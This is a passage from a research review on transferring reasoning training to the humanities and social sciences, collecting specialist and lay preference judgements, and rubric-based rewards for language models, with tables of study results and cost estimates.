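$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Identical profiles give zero. If there were only two types of step, a domain that split them 50–50 would differ by about 0.17 from one that split them 70–30, and by about 0.70 from one that split them 87–13. The measured values were 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive tasks.

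The result fits the finding that gains transfer easily between mathematics and code. Two mathematics benchmarks differ by 0.15 on average, so code is nearly as close to mathematics as mathematics benchmarks are to one another. The result fits the other findings less well, because mathematics is much closer to the knowledge-intensive tasks than code is, yet neither transferred to them. The divergence is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why Hu and colleagues found transfer from knowledge questions to mathematics but not the reverse.

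A profile of this kind records how often a model plans or verifies, but not the content or quality of those steps. For example, a lawyer checking whether a precedent still holds and a programmer running a test could both spend a tenth of their steps on verification.

### Mathematics as practice in thinking at length

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result, and one of its experiments suggests why. The experiment compared two models trained on the same set of about 1,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. One model learned from long solutions in which the writer doubts a step, goes back and tries another route. The other learned from short versions of those solutions, rewritten by GPT-4o.

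Both models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 65.4% on LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension. Training on long solutions raised the score to 73.9%, while training on short solutions to the same problems lowered it to 59.6%. The gain must therefore have come from how the solutions were written.

A third model, LIMO, learned from only 817 examples, all mathematical. It beat its starting model on all six other reasoning tests, including LogiQA, science questions and code. Its answers on LogiQA grew from about 414 tokens to 2,303. Zhou and colleagues infer that the training activated a habit of long reasoning, which the model then applied to every kind of problem. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also helped, though unevenly. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA, but a 7-billion-parameter model only from 40.9% to 41.4%.

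This may account for part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. Their controlled experiment began with a model that had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so the model had little left to learn about reasoning this way from more mathematics. The Llama model had no such training beforehand, and it improved outside mathematics. But the difference in starting models doesn't explain why Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, which began as an ordinary chat model, lost 26 points outside its training subjects.

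This suggests a modest benefit for HSS, since a model that reads a source twice and questions its first inference should make fewer mistakes about what the source implies. That care helps with LogiQA questions and with much legal and historical work. But every LogiQA question has one correct option, and a model can learn to find it without learning to judge which of two sound interpretations is more illuminating.

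### Interference between skills

Training a model on one kind of task can make it much worse at another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. The model's accuracy on CountDown rose from 1% to 77%, but its average score on two coding benchmarks fell from 67.46% to 29.59%.

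The drop was much smaller, from 72.87% to 70.54%, in a version of the model that had already been instruction-tuned. Mixing in a second set of mathematics problems also kept the base model's coding average at 64.23%. Both results suggest that narrow training disrupted how the model presented its answers more than it damaged its knowledge of programming. Li, Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training on code, after which the base model often answered other tasks in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Lower automatic scores on legal or financial questions could have the same cause, and a human reader might see no decline in the answers.

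### Transfer in the other direction

Training on people and their motives may help with mathematics. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on murder-mystery games in which language models play the characters, question one another and vote on who did it. After each game, the method labels every action as good if the winning side took it and bad if the losing side did, then balances the number of examples from each side. The model learns from these labels without seeing any mathematics.

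Its scores on mathematics and instruction following typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 points, and the complicated scripts helped more than the simple ones. Scores on factual knowledge improved only slightly. Cai and colleagues argue that keeping track of who knows what, and planning around it, exercises the same abilities as solving a mathematical problem.

It is less clear whether the model became better at the social task itself. DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, scored the trained characters higher for interaction in most comparisons. But the villagers, who try to identify the murderer, won less often after training. Against an untrained murderer, their win rate fell from 58.1% to 42.7% in the complicated games and from 40.7% to 25.6% in the simple ones. The judge may have rewarded eloquence that didn't help the villagers identify the murderer.

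Hu and colleagues also report transfer from knowledge questions to mathematics. In their controlled experiment, the gains were small but consistent, from 0.5 to 4.4 points on the four mathematics tests. Their evidence from existing models is weaker, since both models trained on finance score lower than their starting versions on three of the four tests.

Gains in algebra from training on social games are evidence that the two share some ability. This makes transfer from mathematics to social tasks more plausible, but none of these results show that it happens, and each direction has to be tested separately.

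### Do reasoning models write better stories?

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the best test of taste among these studies, examines whether models trained to reason write stories that readers find deeper. The researchers chose 20 premises, 15 from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and five from the writers' platform Reedsy, and had pairs of models write a story from each.

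Twenty of the story pairs compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Both were built from the same base model, and R1's further training centred on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so this is the closest public comparison for the effect of such training. But R1's training data and style also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The other 40 pairs compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. In half of these, GPT-5 determined how long it reasoned, and in the other half it was set to reason for longer. The two models probably differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

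Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read all 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote each story. For each pair they had to choose the better story, with no ties, both overall and on authenticity, empathy, engagement, the emotion it provoked and narrative complexity. An ensemble of LLM judges scored the same stories one at a time, and the story with the higher average score counted as the judges' preference.

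| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Judges' choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95% |

All three intervals for the readers include 50%, so the study found no reliable overall preference in either direction. It was also too small to detect a modest one. The researchers estimate that a comparison of this size could reliably detect only preferences at least about 13 points from an even split, and the threshold rises after accounting for differences between readers.

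The separate criteria offer the strongest case for positive transfer. These readers found more empathy in GPT-5's stories than in GPT-4o's in about 69% of choices under both settings, with both intervals above 50%, even though users had widely complained that GPT-5 "reads colder". They also found R1's stories more emotionally provoking than V3's in 61.4% of choices, though they tended to prefer V3's overall. With 18 intervals and no correction for multiple comparisons, one or two might exclude 50% by chance. The GPT-5 result also can't be attributed to training in reasoning, since so much else had changed between the two models.

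### Disagreement among the readers

Any two readers gave the same verdict 53.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of inter-annotator agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.070.

The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste. All seven readers agreed on three of the pairs, so they could recognise a large difference. Most readers were also self-consistent. For six of the seven, at least one of the five criteria closely tracked the overall choice, though which one varied by reader. Some put engagement and authenticity first, while others gave weight to nearly all of the criteria.

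The researchers' second argument, that random responses would not produce such consistency, is weaker than they suggest. A reader who picked a favourite on a whim and then ticked it for every criterion would also be very consistent. The recorded times do not show whether the readers read carefully either. The quickest reader's median was 108 seconds a pair, enough for about 450 words at an ordinary reading speed. Differences in taste and skimming may both have contributed to the disagreement.

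### The judges' bias towards reasoning models

The LLM judges chose the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. The two figures aren't directly comparable. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's version of every story, a judge who shared the majority's taste would choose GPT-5 every time, and that wouldn't be evidence of bias.

That defence fails for the DeepSeek pairs. Readers leaned towards V3, while the judges chose R1 in 19 pairs out of 20, and judges and readers agreed on overall preference only 30% of the time. The judges had seemed reliable beforehand because their scores correlated at 0.644 with readers' ratings of 97 older stories, and the researchers had selected them from several models and prompts for that match. Those stories included work by people and by much weaker models, so the differences in quality were larger.

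Sentence length explains some of the bias. The judges gave higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 barely differ in sentence length, so the judges must have been responding to something else as well. All five judge configurations showed the same preference. The Llama models among them predate the spread of reasoning models, so they are unlikely to have learned this preference from those models' output.

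Because of this bias, a developer who trained a model to reason and then asked an LLM judge whether its stories had improved could report improvement in almost every case, even if human readers were divided. Any claim that technical training improves writing therefore needs evidence from human readers.

### The HSS tasks these studies left out

Of the benchmarks used in the transfer studies, LegalBench and FinBench are the closest to HSS. Both consist of questions with set answers, so among the four kinds of HSS work (fact, interpretation, evaluation and writing), they are closest to fact. None of the studies tested how technical training changes a model's performance on historical interpretation, philosophical argument, literary criticism, analysis of policies on which experts disagree, giving advice or writing academic essays. The psychological-depth study tested writing, but only short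 fiction. The studies also measured only the answers that models produced, so they do not show whether technical training makes a model better or worse at ranking answers written by others.

A direct test of transfer would take one base model, train a copy of it on mathematics and code, and have specialists compare the two models' essays without knowing which model wrote which. It would need to be larger than the story study, because detecting a five-point preference instead of a 13-point one takes nearly seven times as many pairs, or about 135 for each comparison, and more if specialists disagree. The closest test on preference data is an ablation by Peng and colleagues, who removed the humanities and social science material from their training pairs.

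## Preference judgements from specialists and ordinary readers

A developer who wants a model to rank essays or interpretations probably needs preference pairs from the humanities and social sciences. The most direct way to get them is to ask people, and the labels will depend on who is asked.

Specialist judgement comes from people with training in the field, such as lawyers, therapists or published novelists, and measures how well an answer meets the standards they learned. Lay judgement measures what readers without that training like on a single reading. Researchers often recruit these readers through crowdwork sites. Lay readers also differ among themselves, and the Community Alignment dataset collects preferences from people in five countries.

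Behavioural traces, such as upvotes and readership counts, are by-products of what people do for their own reasons. They measure popularity, which depends partly on quality and partly on when a text appeared and how many people saw it. Someone who upvotes a story may never have opened the story marked as worse in a preference pair.

### From prompt to preference pair

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in full how they built a benchmark of stories. They drafted premises from themes in literature and film, each a sentence or two long and built around a conflict or reversal. In one, a philosopher in a nineteenth-century university town discovers that a lifetime's research rests on falsified records. A language model varied the wording, and people removed premises that were illogical or repetitive, which left 624. The researchers then added 600 premises from a Reddit writing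 forum, each with a story that a forum member had written.

Four language models then each wrote a candidate story for every new premise. For the Reddit premises, three models wrote candidates, and the forum member's story was the fourth.

Mixing human and machine texts can spoil training data. When Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model with human stories as chosen and machine stories as rejected, it scored under 30% on their benchmark, where guessing would give 25%. They suspect it learned superficial signs of human authorship instead of quality, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always picked the human story would have scored about 45%.

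The judges were students of English who already held bachelor's degrees. They had to read every candidate for a premise before scoring any, and a reviewer checked a sample of their work after every 50 sets. Other projects do more to prepare their annotators. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators, for example, received eight hours of training.

The students ranked only a minority of the stories from scratch. Four language models first ranked the machine-written stories, and the researchers measured how far the models agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four stories make six pairs, so two rankings that differ on one pair have a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The students ranked the stories themselves for the 230 new premises where the models' average tau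 was below 0.6. For the other 394, they checked the models' ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide. For the Reddit premises, they only confirmed that the human story was the best of the four.

This saved about 30% of the time on the sets that the students only had to check. It also means people produced the full ranking for only 230 of the 1,133 sets in the finished benchmark.

Comparisons should also be blind, so that judges don't know who or what wrote each text, and the texts should appear in random order. Many projects also ask for written reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a general dataset, annotators explained each choice in their own words. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to judge individual phrases in short passages of fiction, and to give a reason whenever they called one novel or creative. One writer praised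 the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for connecting the act of writing to the body.

To check agreement, researchers usually report kappa. If judges agree on a share $p_o$ of items and would agree on a share $p_e$ by luck, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for whether a phrase is novel and 0.72 for whether it makes sense in context. They used a version that fixes $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance, at 50%, because the usual version can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare. These kappas correspond to agreement on 89% and 86% of phrases. But the writers marked only about 7% of phrases as novel and 8% as not making sense in context, and two people marking phrases at random at those rates would agree on about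 87% and 85%. The high kappas therefore mostly reflect agreement that ordinary phrases are ordinary, and are weak evidence that writers notice the same striking ones.

The last step is deciding which pairs to keep. Suppose two judges prefer answer A and one prefers answer B. *HelpSteer2-Preference* discards such a pair as a low-confidence preference. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test of judges for models that read images as well as text, keeps the pair and follows the majority. Xia and colleagues dropped 91 of their 600 Reddit sets because the students were unsure whether the human story was best. A strict rule gives cleaner labels, but in HSS it also removes the questions on which competent readers disagree.

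### Experts and crowds reading the same prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed specialists and ordinary readers the same kinds of pairs of passages. Writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions with a few examples. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

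The judges were 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated readers from the crowdwork site Prolific. They compared a human-written passage with a machine-written one without knowing which was which. They chose which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style, and could not declare a tie. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine's passage and the agreement within each group, measured by kappa.

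| Readers and question | Prompted model | Kappa | Fine-tuned model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| MFA-trained, style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General, quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| General, style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

The shares for the prompted models are calculated from published odds ratios. For writing quality among MFA-trained readers, the ratio is 0.13, which the paper describes as part of a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ratio of machine choices to human choices. It means that these readers chose the human passage 73% of the time, or slightly less than three to one.

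The groups still differ enough to change which passage a preference dataset would usually mark as chosen. When asked to judge quality, the general readers would choose a prompted model's passage over the human one in most pairs, while the MFA-trained readers would usually choose the human one. A reward model trained on either group's labels would learn a real preference, since the general readers' lean towards the machine is far too consistent across thousands of judgements to be luck.

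With fine-tuned models, both groups preferred the machine's passages, so these specialists had no fixed preference for human work. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of machine mannerisms such as clichés. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose passages with higher detection scores. But cliché density explained only about 16% of that relationship, so most of what put these readers off remains unidentified.

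The MFA-trained readers agreed with one another much more (a kappa of 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08). If chance agreement is 50%, two MFA-trained readers agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. Shared training could produce this agreement without making anyone's judgement better. Some of the readers had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own.

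A developer can offset low agreement by asking more people. Treating kappa as the reliability of one reader, the average verdict of $n$ readers has a reliability of

$$\frac{n\kappa}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}$$

General readers agree with each other so little (a kappa of 0.08) that it takes eight of them to match the reliability of one MFA-trained reader. Averaging their judgements would measure ordinary taste more reliably, but the average would still favour the prompted models.

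*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also found that experts strongly preferred human passages to those of prompted models, while lay judges had no clear preference. The reasons they gave help explain the split. Lay judges tended to favour writing that flowed well, was better organised or easier to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and inner life, and how these shape the meaning. One lay judge complained of unbearably long sentences in a passage that imitated David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for writing very long sentences.

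*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reaches a similar result by analysing features of texts that different groups had already judged. The cluster of mostly lay readers favoured readable prose with a rich vocabulary, while the cluster of mostly critics and professional writers gave more weight to theme, rhetorical variety and coherence. The two groups mostly judged texts from different datasets, so differences between the texts may explain part of the contrast.

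Saakyan and colleagues found another difference between experts and crowds when they used GPT-5 to count phrases that seemed novel or out of place. Experts tended to prefer passages with more novel phrases, and perhaps crowds did too. Crowds tended to prefer passages with fewer out-of-place phrases, but the number of these phrases did not predict experts' preferences. GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that writers considered out of place, so its count may reflect a different standard of awkwardness, which crowds may share and experts may not.

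### Story data from voters, students and screenwriters

Reddit votes are the cheapest large source of preferences about stories, but raw vote counts are misleading. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where members post stories in reply to a shared prompt. It excludes stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens, as well as pairs of stories whose vote counts differ by less than 25%.

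They also kept a pair only if the story with more votes was the later one, because stories that appear earlier in the day have longer to collect votes and can reach more readers. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the winner was also the longer story, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

The filters mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on about 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Training on 1.03 million pairs that controlled for posting time but not story length raised its accuracy to 70%, but it scored the longer story higher in most cases. Models trained on the filtered set reached 78%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on the pairs.

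Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what Reddit users prefer. Winning stories often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many losing stories were dry or confusing. Some losing stories were ungrammatical or incoherent, but this wasn't typical. The pairs therefore mostly compare sound texts, as HSS data should, but they reflect the preferences of Reddit users, who tend to like twists and jokes. Fein and colleagues also had 46 British and American crowdworkers compare new machine-written stories that their reward model had ranked best and worst, and the workers' choices supported the rankings. This shows that lay readers outside Reddit share the preferences the model learned, but not that specialists do.

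Xia and colleagues also used readership. Their training set of some 100,000 pairs included about 6,000 from the Chinese site Douban, where the more widely read of two similar stories counted as chosen. These pairs added little to the accuracy of their best reward model, which scored 75.0% on the benchmark judged by English students. Replacing them with machine-made pairs lowered the average to 73.9%, according to the paper, but its separate scores for coherence, creativity and the other criteria, weighted by the number of sets in each, average 75.0% with or without the Douban pairs.

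The best existing model on that benchmark was GPT-4o, at 66.3%, and several dedicated reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Existing models did much worse when the best story was written by a person than when all four were written by machines. One method of scoring stories with a language model picked the best story in 94% of the machine-only sets and 54% of the sets with a human story. The 94% probably overstates its accuracy, because language models had also produced most of the rankings in the machine-only sets.

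Judgements from professionals are scarcer. The test set of *Rewarding Creativity* consists of 500 pairs judged by screenwriters, who saw the characters, the plot so far and an outline before choosing between two continuations. The researchers designed the pairs to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and coherence, and the screenwriters wrote a detailed explanation of each choice. The generative reward model agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also did far better than a scalar reward model.

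Fein and colleagues, by contrast, found scalar and generative models equally good, and asking the generative ones to reason before choosing lowered their accuracy to 72%. They had about ten times as many human labels, which may have let a scalar model learn more than it could from a few thousand. It is also unclear who labelled the training data in *Rewarding Creativity*. The main text says that screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 training pairs, but an appendix says that language models did the labelling.

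The 68.3% is hard to interpret because the description of the test set doesn't include a rate of agreement between screenwriters. Using the reward model to train a story-writing model gave better evidence of its value. Human annotators preferred the resulting stories to those from a model trained with the scalar reward in 66.8% of comparisons, and preferred the other model's stories in 20.9%.

### Counselling and law

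Counselling practitioners agree quite often about which reply is better. *PRMB* (2026) is a benchmark of long dialogues in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour. In each pair of replies, the chosen one is the counsellor's from the source case and the rejected one comes from a language model. The researchers discarded replies that were obviously poor. Three licensed CBT practitioners then judged 200 pairs independently, with no ties, and picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

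CBT gives practitioners a shared idea of what a session should do, which may explain the high figures. But the practitioners were checking existing labels, and a counsellor's reply may have stood out from a model's in ways unrelated to therapy.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) measures agreement more directly. Two psychotherapists judged 200 pairs, both against a set of principles and overall, and agreed on 174 (87%). Their judgements matched the dataset's synthetic labels 88.5% of the time, while a reward model trained on the dataset reached 98.1% accuracy. The model matches the labels more closely than the therapists do, so it has learned patterns from whatever produced them, including some that therapists would reject.

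*LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 pairs covering five levels of legal capability. Annotators followed written criteria. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs (about 67), people agreed with one another about 80% of the time, and with the automatic annotation at about the same rate. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be roughly 70% to 90%. Each pair also comes with a reference answer, so the benchmark is closer to questions of law with a known answer than to open argument.

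Other legal datasets rely less on people. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses the same name, LegalRewardBench, for a different benchmark, which derives its pairs from existing legal questions and answers. It tests whether an answer keeps to the supplied sources and declines when they are insufficient. In *LexReward* (2026), five models answer each question, and scores on written criteria decide which answers are preferred. None of these datasets is built around lawyers choosing between two sound arguments about the same contract, which would provide a different kind of evidence.

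Agreement is higher in the counselling and legal checks than among readers of fiction, but the figures can't be used to rank the fields by difficulty, because the pairs weren't equally close and the instructions and judges were different.

### Scientists' ratings of research ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare fields more evenly in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge research ideas that language models had derived from the researchers' own papers. For each paper, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and its context but left out the author's hypotheses. Another 26 models then proposed their own. Each researcher received five clearly different hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true,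 and willingness to adopt them.

The scientists first had to pass a test on the criteria, and the researchers removed careless responses. In total, 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Bao and colleagues turned ratings into preference pairs by comparing only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. A generous scientist may give a 7 to a hypothesis that a severe one would give a 5, but this doesn't matter if both ratings in a pair come from one person. They ranked each scientist's five hypotheses and used the four pairs of neighbours (first and second, second and third, and so on). The other six pairs follow from those four, and including them led the model to memorise its training data, with about 90% accuracy in training and under 60% on new pairs. Neighbours also tend to be close in quality, which makes them harder to tell apart.

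They then trained Qwen3-14B with a Bradley-Terry loss that accounted for the size of the rating gap. Its accuracy on new pairs was as follows.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The second row, for social science, is lower than biology only for novelty, by five points, which suggests that judgement in the social sciences is not much harder to learn. The gap may have more to do with the amount of data than with the field, because social science supplied 9% of the preprints and biology 68%. If the test pairs had the same proportions, about 450 would be in social science, and a five-point gap would be only about twice its standard error.

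Existing reward models, by contrast, performed close to chance. The best of three leading ones scored 49% on novelty, 53% on feasibility and 55% on probability. It had learned almost nothing from general preference data about how scientists judge ideas, while a 14-billion-parameter model learned a good deal from a few thousand specialists' ratings.

Bao and colleagues compare their results with a human baseline of 61.0%, the rate at which one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's in peer reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. Their models exceed this baseline on every criterion in the table, but the reviewers were comparing whole papers, while the authors in the study were rating short hypotheses about their own work. The baseline also mixes computer science, physics and medicine with social science. No second scientist rated the same hypotheses, so nobody knows how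 well a human colleague would have predicted the ratings.

Scientists judged ideas that resembled their own hypotheses to be more feasible and more probable, but less novel. A reward model could score well partly by learning which ideas look conventional for the field.

The study covers empirical social science that tests hypotheses, mostly from psychology, education and sociology preprints. Whether a hypothesis is likely to be true is a narrower question than whether a reading of a novel is illuminating. The study is good evidence against treating all of the humanities and social sciences as unlearnable, but it did not test the humanities.

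### Whether instructions can raise agreement

The judges in *Multimodal RewardBench* had trouble agreeing even though much of their work was technical. For general requests about images, three judges marked each answer correct or incorrect and then said which was better. In pilot tests, some judges objected to details nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in a photograph was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to ask for major errors and omissions, and explained what these meant for images, reasoning and facts. The share of answers on which all three judges agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

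The same instruction would help an HSS project judge answers that misquote a source or answer only half the question. It would help little with the two replies about Peel's motives, since a judge who followed it strictly might call them equal. Judges would then agree more often because they had stopped answering the question the developer cared about.

The nearest equivalent in HSS is to name the quality that judges should compare. For example, asking which reply weighs the causes better is more specific than asking which reply is better. Bao and colleagues separated novelty, feasibility and probability, and tested scientists on the definitions. The counselling study asked therapists to judge each principle before giving an overall preference. Neither study compared agreement with and without the definitions, so HSS has no counterpart to the rise from 63% to 75%. In the story study, the seven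 undergraduates had very low agreement even with named criteria such as empathy and engagement. Definitions probably help most where a profession already shares a standard.

### What the judgements cost

Published prices vary widely, partly because they buy different things.

| Project | Judges | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| *StoryAlign* | English students | about $10,000 in total, including the annotation platform |
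| *Death of the Novel(ty)* | professional writers | about $100 for 10 passages, or 2–3 hours' work |
| *Multimodal RewardBench* | experts in general subjects, mathematics and 30 academic subjects | $250 an hour |

The *StoryAlign* benchmark cost about $9 for each set of four stories, or $3 for each pair of a chosen and a rejected story, because language models did much of the ranking. The professional writers earned $33 to $50 an hour. At that rate, a close reading of two 400-word passages by three writers costs about $60. A training set the size of LitBench's would cost about $130,000 at StoryAlign's $3 per pair and $2.6 million at the writers' $60, though choosing between two passages would take the writers less time than marking individual phrases.

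Behavioural traces such as Reddit votes are attractive mainly because they are free. Bao and colleagues show another way to keep costs down, by asking specialists about ideas that extend their own research. Their 6,749 participants spent an average of 15 minutes each, or nearly 1,700 hours in total, which would have cost about $420,000 at $250 an hour.

Specialists are affordable for a small test set. Three experts spending 10 minutes on each of 500 pairs would cost about $62,500 at $250 an hour, and much less at the writers' rate. For tens of thousands of training pairs, developers have strong reasons to use votes, students or language models and then check a sample against specialists' judgements, as in the counselling datasets.

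Laboratories also pay specialists for work other than labelling pairs. According to Observer, Anthropic employs the philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith to shape the behaviour and character of its model Claude, and the political philosopher Iason Gabriel leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality. A written principle, such as giving the best case for each side of a moral dispute, can apply to requests that nobody has made yet, while a label records a judgement on only two texts. But someone still has to decide which of two answers follows the principle better.

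## Rubrics: written criteria in place of a correct answer

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to score an answer. The judge checks one criterion at a time, and a formula or a final rating combines the results. Teachers marked essays this way long before anyone applied the method to language models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, separable, and specific enough for different judges to check with the same result.

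Two essays that reach different conclusions about Peel can both meet every criterion in a rubric, whereas an answer key credits only the conclusion it contains, even if another is equally sound. A holistic preference records which essay a reader thought better, but not why. A general principle, such as presenting the best case for each side, leaves the judge to work out what it requires in a particular essay. A rubric for an essay on Peel can spell that out, for example by requiring an explanation of why many Conservatives thought he had betrayed them. The line between principles and rubrics isn't sharp, because some developers apply one rubric to every text in a field.

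### Scoring two answers to one question

The usual rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. A verifiable reward is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

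The two replies about Peel's motives can serve as an example. Reply A lists three causes of his decision, while Reply B judges how much the potato blight explains and cites his earlier tariff cuts. A plausible rubric might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the potato blight | 1.0 | met | met |
| States that Peel had come to believe in free trade | 1.0 | met | not met |
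| Mentions pressure from the Anti-Corn Law League | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Weighs the causes against one another | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Supports its case with Peel's earlier policies | 0.3 | not met | met |

The weights sum to 3.7. Reply A earns 2.7 of that, a reward of 0.73, and Reply B earns 2.0, a reward of 0.54. Reply A, the list of causes that a historian would probably reject, therefore gets the higher reward. But a lenient judge might decide that the tariff cuts imply a belief in free trade and credit B with the second criterion, which would raise B's reward to 0.81, above A's.

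Rubrics can also include faults to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues phrase these positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and give each a weight of 0.9. If the Peel rubric had one such criterion, a blank answer would meet it and score 0.9 out of 4.6, or 0.20. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, instead subtracts a penalty when a fault appears, so a blank answer scores zero.

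### Writing the criteria and training on them

Experts and language models can write rubrics, separately or together. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for requests that have no clearly verifiable answer. Developers usually need a new rubric for every prompt, so the total cost is considerable even when a model writes the rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 prompts, half in medicine and half in science. For each prompt, the model saw a reference answer and produced 7 to 20 criteria. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to a prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them with the rubric, and the algorithm raised the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. In one, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion separately, and the score was the sum of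 the results. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

The overall rating worked better. Training on it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on GPT-4o-mini's ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning what this one judge rates highly. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, but the gain is much smaller.

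A second experiment compared sources of criteria. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

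Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed rating against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The comparison between 32.0% and 23.9% is more useful for the humanities and social sciences, where many questions have no reference answer, because a rubric still helped a great deal without one. A developer could use a good essay as the reference, but the rubric would then favour similar essays. For example, a model writing a rubric from Reply A would probably include criteria about the three causes, while one using Reply B would be more likely to include the weighing of causes.

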